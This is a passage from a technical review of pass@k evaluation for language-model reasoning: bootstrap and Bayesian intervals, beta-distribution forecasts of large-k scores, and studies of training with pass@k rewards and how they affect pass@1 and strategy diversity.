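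A paired bootstrap does the same for any k. It draws 120 problems at random from the original 120, allowing repeats, and recalculates both models' scores on that same selection. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the difference between the scores depends on the choice of problems.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to test a hybrid of their base and trained models, which used the trained model's top token at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' top tokens differed. The hybrid's pass@256 was 67.5%, 6.1 points above the trained model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0) and 5.9 points above the base model (−0.3 to 10.7). So 120 problems are barely enough to establish a 6-point gap, even with hundreds of samples per problem.

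An evaluator who picks out problems because of their results needs to test them again with new samples. Zhang and colleagues found eight problems that the hybrid solved within 16 attempts and neither original model did. The hybrid's success rate on them was 9.4% in those attempts but 3.6% in a later run with 256 attempts. A list of "newly solved" problems will usually overstate the improvement.

Resampling problems doesn't show whether another training run would give the same result. For that, researchers need to train several times with different random seeds and resample the runs as well as the problems. Three runs allow only ten distinct resamples, so the resulting interval is rough and it is better to show every run. Scores can vary even when the same model is evaluated again. In Zhang's evaluations, the base model's pass@1 on the same 120 problems ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%.

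### Bayesian estimates

Hariri and colleagues replace the observed success rate on each problem with a probability distribution over possible success rates. Their method, Bayes@N, first treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After c successes in N attempts, the mean of the updated distribution is (c + 1)/(N + 2). For a problem with no successes in 64 attempts, the estimate is 1.5% with a standard deviation of about 1.5%, which is more realistic than an estimate of zero with no uncertainty. The method then averages the means over the test set and combines the variances into an interval.

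These intervals can show that two models are too close to rank. In a simulation with 30 questions, Hariri and colleagues needed about 199 attempts per question to separate average success rates of 0.608 and 0.621 with 95% confidence. Starting from an older model's results instead of a uniform distribution helped when there were few new attempts, but relying on too many old results made later rankings worse. The intervals cover only the randomness in the model's answers to those 30 questions, so a different set of 30 could reverse the ranking.

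Bayes@N estimates average accuracy, and its uniform starting distribution over success rates would be a poor choice for estimating coverage. After 16 failures on a problem, that distribution implies an expected pass@256 of 94%. Nearly all of that figure comes from the assumption that tiny success rates are rare, since 16 failures are too few to distinguish a 1% success rate from zero.

### Predicting large k from few samples

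Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, instead learn the distribution of success rates from the whole test set. They assume it is a beta distribution, a flexible family with two shape parameters, α and β, and choose the values that best explain the number of successes on every problem. The forecast is

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β),

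where B is the beta function.

They also spend most of the sampling budget on hard problems, which determine the score at large k. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts.

The older approach is to draw a straight line through the measured points on logarithmic axes and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points all come from the same samples and have unequal errors, and that a power law may hold only at large k. Suppose the unsolved share is 0.6/k + 0.05/k^0.1. A line through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts that 0.2% of problems remain unsolved at k = 1,000, but the true share is 2.6%. On real data, the line sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%.

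Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on mathematics, coding and jailbreaking data with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. Its estimates, made from a small part of the data, were generally closer to the measured curve than those of earlier methods. They acknowledge that even with unlimited samples, the method converges to the best-fitting beta distribution, which may not match the real distribution.

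That error can be large. In one of Singh and Singh's analyses of GSM8K, a forecast of this type understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85.

In a beta forecast, the unsolved share eventually falls as k^(−α), so the model with the larger fitted α is always forecast to lead at large enough k, even if the samples contain no information about its rarest solutions. A forecast can help an evaluator decide how many samples to draw, but it can't replace those samples as evidence that two curves cross.

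## Is pass@k still good evidence once a model is trained on it?

If researchers train a model to raise pass@k, a higher pass@k on new problems still shows that the model solves more of them within k attempts. It doesn't show that the model has more strategies for each problem, because the reward doesn't distinguish between correct outputs.

### Turning the metric into a reward

Tang and colleagues were the first to optimize pass@k with reinforcement learning, according to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. The simplest way to do this is to have the policy make k attempts at a problem, then give every attempt a reward of 1 if any succeeds and 0 if all fail.

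Wrong attempts earn credit when another attempt in their group succeeds, which *RSPO* (2025) calls hitchhiking. A correct attempt always earns 1. A wrong attempt earns 1 unless the other k − 1 attempts also fail, so its average reward is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The difference is (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, which *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) identifies as the probability that k − 1 attempts all fail. A correct attempt changes the group's reward only in that case.

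Calculus gives the same factor. Write ∇p for the pass@1 gradient on one problem, the change to the model's parameters that raises the success rate p fastest. By the chain rule, the gradient of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p.

For k = 8, the factor multiplying ∇p is about 5.6 at p = 0.05, 0.06 at p = 0.5 and practically zero at p = 0.95. It exceeds 1 only when p is below about 0.26. It is never negative, so on a single problem the pass@8 reward pushes the policy in the same direction as the ordinary reward and changes only the size of the push.

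If training consisted of one problem and very small, exact gradient steps, the pass@1 and pass@8 rewards would take the policy along the same path at different speeds. The base model in the √(ab) example uses the algebraic route with probability 0.30 and the geometric one with probability 0.10. In a simple policy with one adjustable score for each route and one for failure, both rewards change these probabilities to about 0.80 and 0.10 by the time the success rate reaches 0.9. The pass@8 reward would take far longer to reach that rate, so a policy trained on it may look more balanced after a fixed number of steps just because it has not moved as far along the path.

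### Yu's argument against the objective

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, accepts pass@k as a diagnostic but argues that it is a poor objective. When the success rate is near zero, the factor multiplying ∇p is close to k, but training has to estimate ∇p from sampled successes. If a group contains no success, the estimate is zero, whatever the factor. The ordinary reward has the same problem, so this is no reason to prefer pass@1. When a rare success does occur, the pass@8 reward gives it more weight than the ordinary reward does.

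Yu also objects that the signal vanishes once the success rate is high. *RSPO* gives the example of p = 0.5 and k = 10, where the chance that all ten attempts fail is less than one in a thousand, and calls further reinforcement redundant. That is true for someone who can check ten answers, but someone who gets only one would still benefit from a success rate above 0.5.

The third part of the argument is a theorem about undiscovered strategies. Suppose the correct outputs form two separate sets, M₁, which the policy already finds, and M₂, which has probability below ε. The chance that k samples include anything from M₂ is at most about kε. If all the samples come from M₁, an update that makes them more likely raises the total probability of M₁. As that probability approaches 1, the gap between pass@k and pass@1 closes.

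The proof is less specific to pass@k than the paper's title suggests. Its update makes every sampled output more likely and doesn't include the group reward, so the same result would hold for ordinary training. The proof also doesn't establish that M₂ shrinks, since M₁ can also gain probability from failures, as the algebraic route does in the example above. The theorem does support the narrower conclusion that a pass@k reward, like the ordinary reward, can't reinforce a strategy the policy never samples, and that it gives a correct output from M₂ no more credit than one from M₁.

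### Many problems, one model

A real model trains on thousands of problems with the same parameters, so the factor can change the direction of the overall gradient as well as the speed of training. The overall gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients for each problem. The factor leaves the direction of each problem's gradient unchanged but changes its weight, so a problem with a success rate of 0.05 has about 89 times the weight of one with a success rate of 0.5.

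Training on pass@k can keep a policy from abandoning a useful strategy. In the earlier example of two methods that solve different halves of a test set, suppose the policy can't tell which half a problem belongs to and has drifted from using both methods equally to using the first 90% of the time. Its pass@1 is still 0.5, so the ordinary reward doesn't restore the balance, but its pass@8 has fallen from 0.996 to 0.785. The pass@8 reward gives a weight of 3.8 to problems that need the neglected method and almost none to the others, which moves the policy back towards using both. Yu's objection still holds when both methods solve the same problems.

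Training on pass@k can also make the model worse at single attempts. Suppose an update lowers the success rate on one problem from 0.50 to 0.40 and raises it on another from 0.05 to 0.06. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 falls from 27.5% to 23%, but pass@8 rises from 66.6% to 68.7%.

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) looked for this conflict in real models in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*. On 86 hard and 464 easy MATH problems, they found that updates that would help DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the hard problems tended to lower its average success rate. The easy problems dominated the combined update when all problems had equal weight, but pass@k weighting made the hard ones dominate, and the update then pointed against the pass@1 gradient. They left out problems of intermediate difficulty, so this shows that the conflict can occur but not how common it is.

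They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on a pass@8 reward in five separate runs and tested it on MATH-500. After 500 steps, pass@8 had risen from 83.8% to 85.5% and pass@1 had fallen from 70.1% to 67.7%. The gap between them widened by about 4 points, but more than half of that came from the fall in pass@1, so treating the wider gap as a sign of more exploration would count lost reliability as a gain.

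### Pass@k Training

The evidence for the objective is mostly experimental. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) first divided a problem's samples into groups of k, rewarded each group and applied GRPO-style scoring to the group rewards. They later calculated the average score over every possible group of k, which removes the noise from the choice of groups.

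With 32 samples per problem, the formula for ordinary GRPO gives a problem with 16 correct samples about three times as much weight as a problem with one, measured by the sum of the absolute scores. The formula for Pass@k Training at k = 8 reverses this, giving the problem with 16 correct samples only about a third as much weight as the problem with one.

They tested the method on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles. The table gives pass@1 and pass@k in percent.

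| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: pass@1 | pass@k | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct: pass@1 | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary reward | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k reward | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Pass@k reward, then ordinary reward | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

The smaller model gained a great deal, and the gain carried over to pass@1 once it switched back to the ordinary reward. Its largest improvement was on cryptography puzzles, where pass@1 was 1.2% after ordinary training and 96.9% after both stages. The larger model reached 95.8% on those puzzles with ordinary training alone, and for it the overall benefit was under 2 points. So the pass@k reward seems to have helped most where ordinary training had got stuck. (The second stage may also have helped the smaller model by adding more training.)

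Chen, Qin and colleagues also tested whether the method improved exploration. On maze tasks, they measured the share of distinct answers among the wrong responses, which stayed about level under ordinary training and was higher under Pass@k Training. On puzzles, policy entropy fell to a low value under the ordinary reward, but under the pass@k reward it stayed fairly high and began to rise after about 200 steps.

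Neither measurement shows whether the model can solve a problem in more than one way. A model can vary its wrong answers while always taking the same route through each maze it solves, and entropy also counts variety among failures. The reward doesn't favor variety among wrong answers on a given problem. But it produces much smaller updates on problems the model already solves fairly often, and this alone could keep the policy from becoming so concentrated.

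### Pass@K Policy Optimization

Walder and Karkhanis separate k from the number of samples, n, by averaging over all groups of k within the n samples. In the version they used for training, with a pass-or-fail reward, a correct sample gets credit only for groups in which it is the only success. With n = 16 and k = 8, if a lone success gets a credit of 1, two successes get 0.53 each and eight get about 0.001 each. With ten or more successes, the credit is exactly zero because every group of eight contains at least two successes.

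They compared k = 8 with the ordinary reward on held-out problems, with three runs for each setting. Scores are percentages.

| Model and task | pass@1: ordinary reward | pass@8 reward | pass@16: ordinary reward | pass@8 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, code | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, code | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
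| Gemma2-9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

On mathematics and code, training with the pass@8 reward lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 4 points and raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points. Starting with k = 8 and switching to k = 1 after 1,500 steps kept a gain in pass@k without the loss in pass@1. The Llama figures are rough. After ordinary training, Llama's coding score rises by 0.07 points from one attempt to two and then by 1.77 from two to four, but each extra attempt can't add more to a single policy's true pass@k than the one before.

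The results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, are the strongest evidence against Yu's conclusion. With the ordinary reward, Gemma sampled a correct solution at least once for only 12% of the training puzzles. With the pass@8 reward, that rose to 84%, and pass@1 on new puzzles rose along with pass@16. Tang and colleagues' method, which sets k equal to n, reached only 22%. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to its noisier gradient estimates, so a bad result from one pass@k method doesn't necessarily mean the objective is flawed.

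### When there is almost nothing to reinforce

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tried a pass@k reward on much harder mathematics problems, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. The pass@k reward made no more of these problems solvable than the ordinary reward did, and larger values of k did worse. We'd expect this from the first part of Yu's argument.

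The two results are compatible if the ARC puzzles were hard but not out of the policy's reach. Ordinary training solved some of them, so there were successes to reinforce, and skills learned on those could transfer to the rest. When a policy finds almost no solutions, it needs information from elsewhere. Qu and colleagues supplied it by putting the start of a human solution in the prompt during training, and the model could then solve more of the problems without the hint.

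### Did the extra successes bring extra strategies?

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, come closest to a direct test. They trained three models separately with GRPO, Pass@k Training and their own method, UCPO, which gives larger updates to correct outputs that the policy rarely produces. Compared with GRPO, Pass@k Training raised average pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.1, 0.2 and 2.8 points for the three models. It also lowered pass@1 by 5 to 7 points, although Chen, Qin and colleagues had reported little or no loss.

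They then measured the share of mathematical expressions in each correct solution that didn't appear in the other correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 0.182 for GRPO, 0.187 for Pass@k Training and 0.215 for UCPO. The small difference between GRPO and Pass@k Training could come from Pass@k Training's lower pass@1, since an expression is more likely to be unique when there are fewer correct solutions to compare it with. The measure counts expressions rather than strategies, but it provides no evidence that higher pass@64 came with many new approaches.

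Results for MaxRL, which combines objectives for different numbers of attempts, are more mixed. In the database experiment by Moussa and colleagues, it preserved more strategies than GRPO but still lost most of the base model's. On one set of graph-coloring problems, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that the effective number of colorings a small model used was 1.13 after MaxRL and 1.04 after a variant of GRPO. Regularly retraining on one stored example of every coloring found so far raised these figures to 1.48 and 1.55. This step trains the model equally on every known solution, which neither reward does.

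To find out whether pass@k training has added strategies, an evaluator should compare correct outputs with one another, before and after training. d'Aliberti and colleagues propose the probability that two correct outputs to the same problem use different strategies,

1 − Σ r_s²,

where r_s is strategy s's share of the correct outputs. For the earlier pair of policies with identical pass@k, this is 0.56 for the one with three strategies and 0 for the one with a single strategy. Unlike a count of strategies per k attempts, this probability doesn't rise merely because the model succeeds more often.

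Like the Vendi score, it gives little weight to rare strategies, so the evaluator should also count the distinct strategies in the same number of correct outputs from each model.

Measures of wording can't replace a count of the approaches a model uses. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* tested several training methods designed to preserve diversity and found that all the trained models covered fewer approaches than the base model. None kept significantly more than plain GRPO.
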